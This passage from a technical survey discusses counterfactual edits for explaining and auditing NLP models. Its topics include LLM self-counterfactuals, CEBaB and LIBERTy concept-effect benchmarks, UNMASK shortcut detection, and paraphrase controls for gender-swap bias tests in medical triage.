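| Mistral Small 24B | 98%, 99% | 84%, 98% | 53%, 99% | 0%, 86% |

On arithmetic, Mistral's success rate rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier messages were visible. Those messages state the intended answer, so the model could have copied it. A check in the same conversation therefore can't show whether the edit works.

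In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for this way of asking, the larger model of the same family produced working edits more often in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models tend to do so more often.

A high success rate can also come from rewriting most of the text. Gemma's edits of film-review sentences changed the answer 99% of the time, but the average edit distance was 72% of the length of the text. Changing a whole sentence from praise to criticism will change almost any classifier's answer.

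To tell whether an edit is larger than necessary, we need to know the smallest one that works. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) made this possible by using tasks with very few possible inputs. In one, a model had to say whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers ran each model on all 1,600 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. The other tasks were predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

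They then asked seven models for edits in two ways, either with no further instructions or with instructions to make the smallest change that would alter the answer. For an edit that worked, the overshoot is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest input that would have worked, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the dataset. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
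|---|---|---|---|
| No further instructions: average overshoot | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| No further instructions: found a nearest input | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: average overshoot | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change: found a nearest input | 26% | 24% | 18% |

Without further instructions, all of o3's edits changed its answer, but many were extreme. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room and floor. A user can learn from this that o3 expects big houses to be expensive, but not how big a house must be for o3 to value it above $1.5 million. When o3 had to make the smallest change, only about 40% of its edits changed its answer. The other models had the same problem, and none found a nearest input more than 32%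 of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failed edits. o3 could measure the distances between houses, since it was right every time it had to pick the nearest of four houses to a given one. The answers were also stable enough to predict. When the income question was reworded in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

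A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but treated the task as being about another model's decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training doesn't reward a model for knowing what it would answer in another conversation.

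These models are well behind current ones, which may do better. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), also uses older models, ten from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. It measures whether the edits change the prediction, how close they stay to the original, and how much they overlap with the words that people marked as decisive. The overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since an accurate explanation would score badly on it if the model decided by the rating at the end of a review.

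### Natural edits and revealing edits

Edits that change a model's answer and read naturally often change the gold label too. In one MiCE example, a viewer who wept at an old romance says that you can only enjoy the film. In the edited version, the viewer suffered through it and says that you can safely skip it. Any competent classifier should change its answer from positive to negative, so we learn little about this particular classifier from the edit. We learn more from changing "7/10" to "4/10" because most readers would still take the review as praise.

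An edit can also be useful because it corrects the model's answer. Ross and colleagues used a passage about a man named Mark, who goes up in a friend's small plane and afterwards thanks the friend for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up, the model answered "twice". When MiCE replaced "two trips" with "tricks", the model correctly answered "only once". This suggests that the model had taken the joke literally. The edit would not work as a contrast item with a new label, because the gold label stayed the same.

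A search that only minimizes distance can find changes too small for people to see, as often happens with image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding such adversarial changes is the same problem as finding counterfactuals, with a different measure of distance. The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real ones, so Wachter and colleagues want a counterfactual to be a possible input as well as a close one.

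How realistic the edits need to be depends on who will use the explanation. A loan applicant can't act on an impossible change, but a developer looking for faults may want to see the strange inputs that a fluent editor would never write.

### Flips with no basis in the training data

Even a possible input can get its prediction by accident. A classifier has to label every input, including those unlike any of its training examples, and it can end up with small regions of one label surrounded by another. The nearest counterfactual may lie in such a region.

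Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model predicts the same label all along the path. They call it unjustified if there is no such path. To look for unjustified regions around a test case, they sampled many points near it, kept those with the other label and linked points that were close together. They counted a group of linked points as an island if it never connected to a correctly classified training example with that label.

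They tried this on four small datasets of numerical features, using random forests and, for one dataset, a second kind of classifier. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of test cases had an unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure was for data on whether defendants reoffend.

Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods still found mostly justified counterfactuals, with 84% to 100% justified on housing and reoffending data and 63% to 83% on two simpler datasets.

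An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, which does give the other answer for that input. But it is a poor basis for advice, because the applicant or patient would be relying on an accident of training. For someone auditing the model, the island may be the most important thing to find.

The definition doesn't directly apply to text, because there is no continuous path between two sentences. MiCE's editor produces edits that resemble real reviews, which may help them avoid the strangest inputs. But nobody has checked whether each edit connects to a training example in this way.

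### What a flip leaves open

Running the model on the edited text and seeing the answer change shows that the edit as a whole changes the prediction, but not which parts of the edit were necessary. We can work that out if the edit is truly the smallest that produces the target prediction. Suppose the nearest counterfactual for a law student changes both race and exam score. Restoring the original race would move the input closer to the student, so the restored input can't have the target prediction, or it would have been the nearest counterfactual itself. The change of race was therefore necessary, given the new exam score.

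This reasoning fails for MiCE edits because they may include changes that had no effect on the model's answer. A 17% edit to a 230-word review changes about 40 words. As with the rewritten review about the gags, we can only find out which changes mattered by running the model again.

An edit that flips the answer also doesn't show that the unchanged parts of the input are irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination. If the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but one that changes only their exam score doesn't rule this out, because a different edit that changed race might also have worked. They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since a single one may depend on something the person can't change.

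A single changed answer also doesn't establish a general rule. Wu and colleagues found an NLI item about a woman holding a baby by a window, with the hypothesis "This woman is looking out the window". The model correctly answered "neutral". When they changed "is" to "isn't", it answered "contradiction", but with "is not" it stayed at "neutral". This difference between the two forms didn't hold more generally. When they generated negated versions of 895 items that the model had correctly labeled neutral, each form changed its answer to "contradiction" around 43% of the time. Replacing a word like "a" or "the" with "no" did so in 92.8% of cases. Some of those changes will have been correct, since a hypothesis about "no woman" can contradict a premise that describes one, so the rate alone doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

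## Testing whether a model uses a pattern found in its data

MiCE starts with a model and searches for an edit that changes its answer. A researcher can also start with a pattern in the training data, such as the link between "no" and contradiction, and test whether a model relies on it. To do this, the researcher edits the pattern and measures how the model's output changes.

### Cues that a model can override

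A classifier that sees only the hypothesis does well on SNLI, so a classifier that sees both sentences could do well while ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a RoBERTa model ignored it. They chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier or a word-counting classifier got right, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the gold label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox in a green field, contradicts this. In the edited premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara.

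RoBERTa got 73% of the 300 edited items right, so it must have used the premise in many of them. It got 90% right when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% when the edit turned a neutral item into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but does not prove it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on cues in only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

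### The effect of a concept on a model

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset for measuring how much a classifier's output depends on a concept, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Crowd workers edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, each time making one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned and leaving the others alone. Five workers then rated each of the resulting 15,089 texts from one to five stars.

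In a simplified example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has a gold label of four stars. Changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" lowers the label to two stars, while adding praise for the music leaves it at four. Each edit therefore targets an aspect of the meal, whether or not the overall label changes.

If f(x) is a model's output for the original review and f(x′) its output for the edited one, the effect of the change on the model is

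f(x′) − f(x).

The average over many pairs is the concept's overall effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives these probabilities to the five ratings:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effect | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The model's average predicted rating for this review falls from 4.1 to 2.3 stars, so worse food lowers it by 1.8 stars. The calculation does not use the gold label.

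Abraham and colleagues measured the effects on a BERT classifier and compared them with the changes in the crowd's ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | BERT's predictions | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

They describe the two sets of figures as well aligned. The order is the same, but service moved BERT's predictions about 45% more than it moved people's ratings. The human ratings alone could not have revealed this difference. If good service accompanies good food in ordinary reviews, BERT could have learned to treat good service as a sign of a good meal overall.

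### Grading explanation methods

Many methods estimate a concept's effect without the edited text. Researchers can grade these methods with CEBaB, using the measured effect as the correct answer. Suppose a method estimates exactly half of each change in the lobster example. Its direction is right, so its cosine distance from the measured effect is zero. The measured effect has a size of 0.88 (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), and the estimate is half that size, so the error in size is 0.44.

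Abraham and colleagues found that a simple baseline did best. To estimate the effect of better service, the baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review. Only two of the more elaborate methods matched it on any measure. The comparison was uneven because the baseline used both the direction of the change and predicted labels for every aspect, while several of the other methods had neither.

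A language model can also write the missing edit. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues had ChatGPT change one aspect of a review, then ran the classifier under study on the edited review. This method had roughly half the baseline's error on CEBaB. A small T5 model trained on CEBaB's human edits did slightly better.

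*LIBERTy*, CEBaB's latest successor, reverses that ranking. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that using human edits as the standard favors methods that edit as people do. They replaced the human edits with three synthetic datasets, covering job applications, medical complaints and interviews about workplace violence. In the job applications, equations determine how an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and GPT-4o turns the resulting values into a personal statement. To make a counterfactual, they change one value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same random inputs.

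The table shows average errors on both benchmarks. The models and tasks differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| How the method obtains the second text | CEBaB | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model edits the original | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Match on predicted concepts | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Match using a model trained on the task | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Part of the reversal comes from how LIBERTy defines the effect. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender also changes their education and experience, through equations that the editing model is not given. An edit that changes only the gender measures a different effect, which is arguably more useful for detecting discrimination. Letting the editing model adjust the affected attributes did not help. In a comparison on job applications, its error was 0.57 when it could adjust them and 0.54 when it had to keep everything else fixed.

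The winning method also had an advantage when explaining a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, because it uses another fine-tuned DeBERTa to find matches. Its error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responds little to demographic attributes, and they credit its developer's efforts against bias. On job applications, its response to gender was 0.21, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for three models trained on the task. But those three models were trained on data in which gender affects the outcome, and GPT-4o was not. In the workplace-violence interviews, GPT-4o had the largest response to race of the five models tested.

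The same kind of measurement can check whether language models accurately explain their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a method that removes or replaces concepts in medical questions and questions about social bias, then estimates how much each concept affects the model's answer. The method compares these effects with the reasons the model gives.

### From an odds ratio to a tested pattern

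In CEBaB, people chose the four concepts in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for patterns as well as the test of whether a model uses them. Their opening example is that "never" goes with contradiction in MultiNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86. The figure actually belongs to a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". The published percentages imply roughly these counts in a sample of 1,500 sentence pairs:

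| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Negation word in the hypothesis** | 158 | 139 |
| **No negation word** | 342 | 861 |

Among examples with a negation word, the odds of contradiction are 158 to 139, or 1.14. Among those without one, they are 342 to 861, or 0.40. The odds ratio is about 2.86. These counts come only from the data, so they cannot show that a model relies on negation.

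To find candidate patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without the gold labels. It proposed 625 patterns, each with a rule, written as a line of Python code, that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description. Removing faulty rules and near-duplicates left 172 patterns.

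The researchers then ran every rule on 70% of the pairs and repeated the test on the other 30%. With 172 patterns and three labels, about 26 of the 516 possible links would pass an uncorrected 5% significance test by chance. They therefore corrected for the number of tests and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both portions. They kept the ten patterns that scored best on a combination of strength, frequency and precision.

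BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, were tested only after the patterns had been found. The first check used pairs that contain a pattern but don't have its usual label. For all ten patterns, both models gave the usual label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern. This suggests that the models use the patterns, but pairs with negation words, for example, may differ from other pairs in many other ways.

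The decisive test uses edits. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the gold label, the opposite of what the writer of a contrast item does. The Python rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If *y* is the label that goes with the pattern, the shift in the model's probability is

Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair).

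If BERT's probability of contradiction falls from 0.90 to 0.78, for example, the shift is −12 points. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if the average shift was below −3 points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The paired test compares each edited item with its own original, so differences in difficulty between the originals do not affect the result.

### One dataset, two verdicts

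The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with BERT's average shift for each in percentage points.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | BERT's shift | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
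| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

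BERT and RoBERTa had the same training pairs, so each pattern has one odds ratio, but the verdict on whether a model uses it can differ between the two. Any procedure that used only the dataset to decide whether a model relies on opposite absolutes would give the same answer for both. If the two differing verdicts on this pattern are right, that answer must be wrong for one of the models. This is an actual case of what the logical argument about contrast sets predicts.

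The evidence that the models differ is stronger for the pattern with "no" or "none", where RoBERTa's shift was close to zero across 78 pairs. For opposite absolutes there were only 47 pairs, and RoBERTa's probability also tended to fall, though by less than 3 points. Ravuru and Srivastava tested each model separately. Testing the difference between the models' shifts would have been more direct. They got the same verdicts when they repeated the test with three training runs per model, but they used the same edits each time.

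BERT and RoBERTa also differ in design and in the text used to train them before MultiNLI, so someone with access to all their training data might have predicted the difference. Those factors cannot explain the variation among the 100 BERT models trained by McCoy and colleagues. These models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the final layer, yet their results on the subject-object swaps in HANS varied widely. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that varying the random start of pretraining as well lowers agreement between models from 88% to 82% on such items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

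The last row of the table is weaker evidence than Ravuru and Srivastava suggest. They cite it as proof that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the pattern. But BERT's shift of −7.4 points was larger than its shift for one of the confirmed patterns, and the test had only 27 pairs. They estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a shift of that size.

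For sentiment, the test did not confirm that BERT uses any of the patterns. The ten patterns found in each of two film-review datasets were mostly lists of words such as "awful" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probability by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava infer that BERT has learned to ignore these correlations, but it may use them along with other evidence. A review that is still negative without "awful" must contain other words that express dislike, and a classifier that uses both would hardly change its prediction.

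### Edits that remove more than the pattern

When a pair contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o removes them together. In one pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". A single edit removed four patterns, including the negation words, so a fall in probability could not be attributed to any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shifts they measured are upper limits on each pattern's contribution.

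In the edited hypothesis, the temples "cannot" take this form. The rule's word list includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded that the negation had been removed.

Some edits also change the gold label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five had weakened the original relationship, for instance by turning "never" into "rarely". If one contradiction in ten became neutral, a perfect model's probability of contradiction would fall by almost 100 percentage points on those pairs and by nearly 10 on average across all pairs. That is about as large as most of BERT's confirmed shifts. The five cases were borderline, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Label changes also can't easily explain the three patterns that the test confirmed only for BERT, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edits.

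Another difficulty is that both models were trained on the original sentences but not the edited ones, so any rewording might lower their confidence. Removing shared words can also make an inference harder. A hypothesis that is allowed to share only two words with its premise needs synonyms almost throughout, which could lower even a shortcut-free model's confidence in the entailment. Testing the models on harmless paraphrases of the same originals would show how much of the shift comes from rewording alone.

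*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy, developed for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original. Both rewrites should then contain any polish or change of tone that rewriting usually adds, so these effects should cancel out.

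### Patterns that nobody proposed

UNMASK can test only patterns that a language model proposes and can express as a rule about the text. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this leaves out writing style, topic and subtler cues of meaning. The method can also miss simple patterns. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or harmless, people had marked mentions of eight identity groups. The proposed patterns covered six of them but missed "male" and "female". When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with an open model on the MultiNLI pairs, eight of the final ten patterns were similar. A result of "no shortcuts confirmed" therefore applies only to the patterns tested, and the model may still use others.

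The method also can't show whether relying on a pattern is a fault. On CivilComments, the largest shift, about 66 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "awful" is part of what makes a review negative.

### Retraining with the confirmed patterns

Once a pattern is written as a rule, a program can find every training example that contains it. For each confirmed pattern in MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava used such a rule to sort training examples into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of the pattern, and then cut the groups to the same size. In the resulting data, the pattern no longer predicts the label.

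Another method, product of experts, keeps all the data. A small helper model predicts the label based only on which patterns are present. The main model trains in combination with the helper, so it gains little from learning what the helper has already learned. A weighted version also gives more influence to rare combinations of pattern and label. The table shows accuracy on HANS, where guessing scores 50%.

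| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 74.5 |
| Further training on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0 | 78.6 |

The weighted method produced the largest gain, 12.58 points for BERT, while balanced groups added 4.4. Both product-of-experts versions lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items by at most 1.2 points. The gain was concentrated where BERT had been weakest. On pairs that share all their words but are not entailments, its accuracy rose from 10% to 55%, though results varied widely between the three training runs. It still got about four in five items wrong when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise.

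Counting single words was enough to get much of the gain without UNMASK's search. With an unweighted product of experts, patterns from the word count raised BERT to 60.5% in one run, compared with an average of 63.8% for UNMASK's patterns. On CivilComments, balanced groups raised BERT's accuracy on its worst combination of identity group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above a published result of 70.1% for groups that people had labeled by hand.

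There is little evidence that confirming the patterns first makes retraining more effective. Ravuru and Srivastava compared using all ten CivilComments patterns with using only the nine that also passed a stricter test on BERT, in which each edit removed just one pattern. Dropping the tenth raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs, and did not consistently help RoBERTa.

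## Telling the effect of an edit from sensitivity to any rewording

When UNMASK removed a pattern from a sentence pair, BERT's probability of the usual label fell, but the rewording alone may have caused part of the fall. The same doubt applies to any test that edits a text and compares a model's outputs. As a control, Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as much of the text.

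### What a gender swap also changes

Their comparison of gender swaps with paraphrases, mentioned earlier, used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Each question describes a patient and offers four answers. They left out questions where gender matters clinically, so swapping the patient's gender should never change the right answer. In one version, they replaced every gendered word with its opposite. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one sentence. The table shows how often each change altered the answers of two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

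| Model | Gender swapped | One sentence paraphrased | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Paraphrasing changed almost as many of the smaller model's answers as the gender edit did, with a gap of about seven questions. The 14.9% therefore does not show that the model treats men and women differently in one case out of seven. The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but its gap was about 13 questions, which is weak evidence of a real gender effect.

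An edit can change a patient's gender in many ways, such as by changing the pronouns or replacing "male" with "female", and each also alters the text in other respects. In causal terms, the edit is a compound treatment because it changes both the variable of interest and the words that express it. Reading the result as "the effect of gender" assumes treatment variation irrelevance, meaning that every version of the edit would have the same effect. If the model reacts to wording, this assumption fails and "the effect of gender" has no single value.

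One response is to define the edit so narrowly that only one version exists. Another is to try many versions and show that the effect is stable across them. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much change rewording alone could produce, and test whether the edit's average effect exceeds it.

### A matched paraphrase for every edit

Their method has five steps:

1. Make the edit and measure what share of the tokens it changes. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text.
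2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase, recording the probability of each possible answer.
4. Measure how far the edit moved these probabilities, and how far the paraphrase did.
5. Subtract the paraphrase's distance from the edit's for each question, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

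One patient, a 28-year-old woman, writes that her arms ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens, so the matched paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense".

The matching matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they altered 60%.

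For the distance, Yang and colleagues mainly recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

This distance detects many effects that counting changed answers misses. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. If the matched paraphrase lowered it to 0.93, a figure invented here for comparison, the answer would stay "yes" in both cases, but the edit would have lowered the probability by 0.10 and the paraphrase by only 0.02.

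| Text | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | Yes | 0 |
| Edited | 0.85 | Yes | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased | 0.93 | Yes | 0.001 |

The answer is "yes" every time, so counting changed answers shows no effect of either rewording. The distances differ by 0.020, and the paired test uses that difference. Counting can also exaggerate an effect, because a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer even though the distance is only 0.0003.

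To check that the test could detect a strong effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models they tested changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after paraphrasing. Making the patient a year older had almost no detectable effect on answers to the same question.

### The triage study reanalyzed

The control changes how an earlier result should be interpreted. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with 36 medical students. Both groups read descriptions of patients and answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, should come to a clinic, and needed tests or other resources. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others added hedges such as "kind of", or colorful language such as "wow" and "really". Gourabathina and colleagues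 concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the students were.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model side of the study with 100 cases, two Llama 3.1 models and matched paraphrases. They applied five measures of change to each of the 24 combinations of four edits, three questions and two models, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five tests were significant, all for colorful language and the smaller model, and none involving gender. The five measures use the same cases and largely overlap, so the number of combinations that showed an effect, two of 24, may be more informative.

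The colorful language changed the smaller model's advice about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. This comparison is less reliable than those for gender, because it is hard to write a paraphrase that changes as much as a heavily rewritten message. Among edits that altered over 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within the intended margin, and the rest changed too little. But half of the paraphrases for colorful language reached at least 97% of their target, so Yang and colleagues doubt the mismatch explains the effect.

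The reanalysis shows that the evidence for a special sensitivity to gender is weak. It doesn't show that the models are as steady as the medical students, because it includes no human answers to the paraphrases. A model that changes its medical advice after a harmless rewording still has a fault, but training it to ignore gender would not fix that fault.

### Effects that survive the control

A real gender effect did appear when Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described professors or nurses. They measured the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". Because they expected a bias in a particular direction, they fitted

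change in log-odds = βd + error,

where *d* is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male.

Swapping gender in both directions helps separate its effect from that of rewording. Suppose that any rewording raises the log-odds by 0.2, and that changing the gender to female lowers them by 0.5 while changing it to male raises them by 0.5. The swap to female then changes the log-odds by −0.3 and the swap to male by +0.7. With equal numbers of each, β is half the difference, (−0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.5, and the effect of rewording cancels out.

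The measured β was about −0.5 for both models and was highly statistically significant across 4,472 biographies. A shift of that size would lower an undecided model's probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were seldom undecided, and the larger one changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. The bias would therefore be easy to miss by counting changed answers.

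A simpler placebo is a neutral word in the same position. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports that in a selection task, adding "Black" raised five models' average F1 score by 0.102 and adding "White" raised it by 0.025. Adding "standing" lowered it by 0.008, so the extra word alone doesn't explain the two increases.

### No excess effect, or no effect

Whether an edit passes the test depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues also tried putting the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each case. Against this baseline, the hedges and colorful language had significant effects on both Llama models. The added sentence changes far fewer tokens than the style edits do, which probably explains much of the difference. The placebo edits in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) have a similar limitation, because they are smaller than the human rewrites from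 CEBaB that they are compared with.

Asking the same question repeatedly is an even weaker baseline, because it measures only the randomness in a model's answers. In 14 of the 24 triage combinations, the edit had a larger effect than this randomness. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing, although the two tests used different statistics.

A paraphrase can also set the baseline too high if it changes the meaning. In a medical case, a small change of wording can make a symptom seem more serious. The placebo edits in *Decodability Is Not Validity* show how hard this is to check. One language model accepted 88–97% of them, while a stricter one accepted 44–72% and often rejected edits because a synonym had made the text less fluent or changed its meaning. If some paraphrases alter the meaning, a real effect of gender has to be larger to stand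 out. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline, rather than as evidence that the edit has no effect.

Researchers can learn what a test could have missed by adding effects of known size. Kumar (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation*, which studies whether models stereotype less in other languages than in English. Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average score by about 0.008. Translating them into Hindi lowered it by 0.030, clearly more than the effect of rewording, but translating them into Spanish lowered it by only 0.007. Kumar then added artificial shifts to the reworded English scores. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of trials but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%, so it would usually miss a small real drop in Spanish.

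A test can also miss an effect by ignoring its direction. Yang and colleagues reexamined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet in a test that ignored direction, none of the 14 changes of gender, race or age differed significantly from paraphrasing.

These tests compared only the size of the change. Suppose that changing the race adds 1 to the log-odds in every scenario, while paraphrasing adds 1 in half of them and subtracts 1 in the rest. The distances could be similar, but only the change of race consistently favors one group. Yang and colleagues did not use their regression here because they compared each profile with a single reference profile instead of swapping profiles in both directions. They could still have tested whether the average signed shift differs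 between race changes and paraphrases, which would be more relevant to discrimination.

### Explaining behavior found in real conversations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking only for large effects. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behavior in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out surprising behavior, proposes causes and tries about 10 to 15 edits, with 30 new responses to each. Claude then judges how well the results support its explanation.

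A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by putting the top at 9. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it did so in about 57% of responses, which supports the explanation that names suggesting limits mislead the model.

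Removing all the surrounding code left the error rate at about 93%. Edits that fail in this way partly serve as placebos. If any change to the prompt were enough to correct Gemma's errors, this much larger edit should have lowered the error rate too.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of a change can be as high as 13 points, so a 50-point change is unlikely to be due to chance. But subtle effects, like the gender bias in the biographies, fall below the 50-point threshold.

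Three filters then removed unsuitable claims:

- A language model rated how concrete the proposed cause was, which excluded vague associations.
- An agent made the edit again from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and kept the claim only if the result recurred.
- Another check removed edits that changed several things at once.

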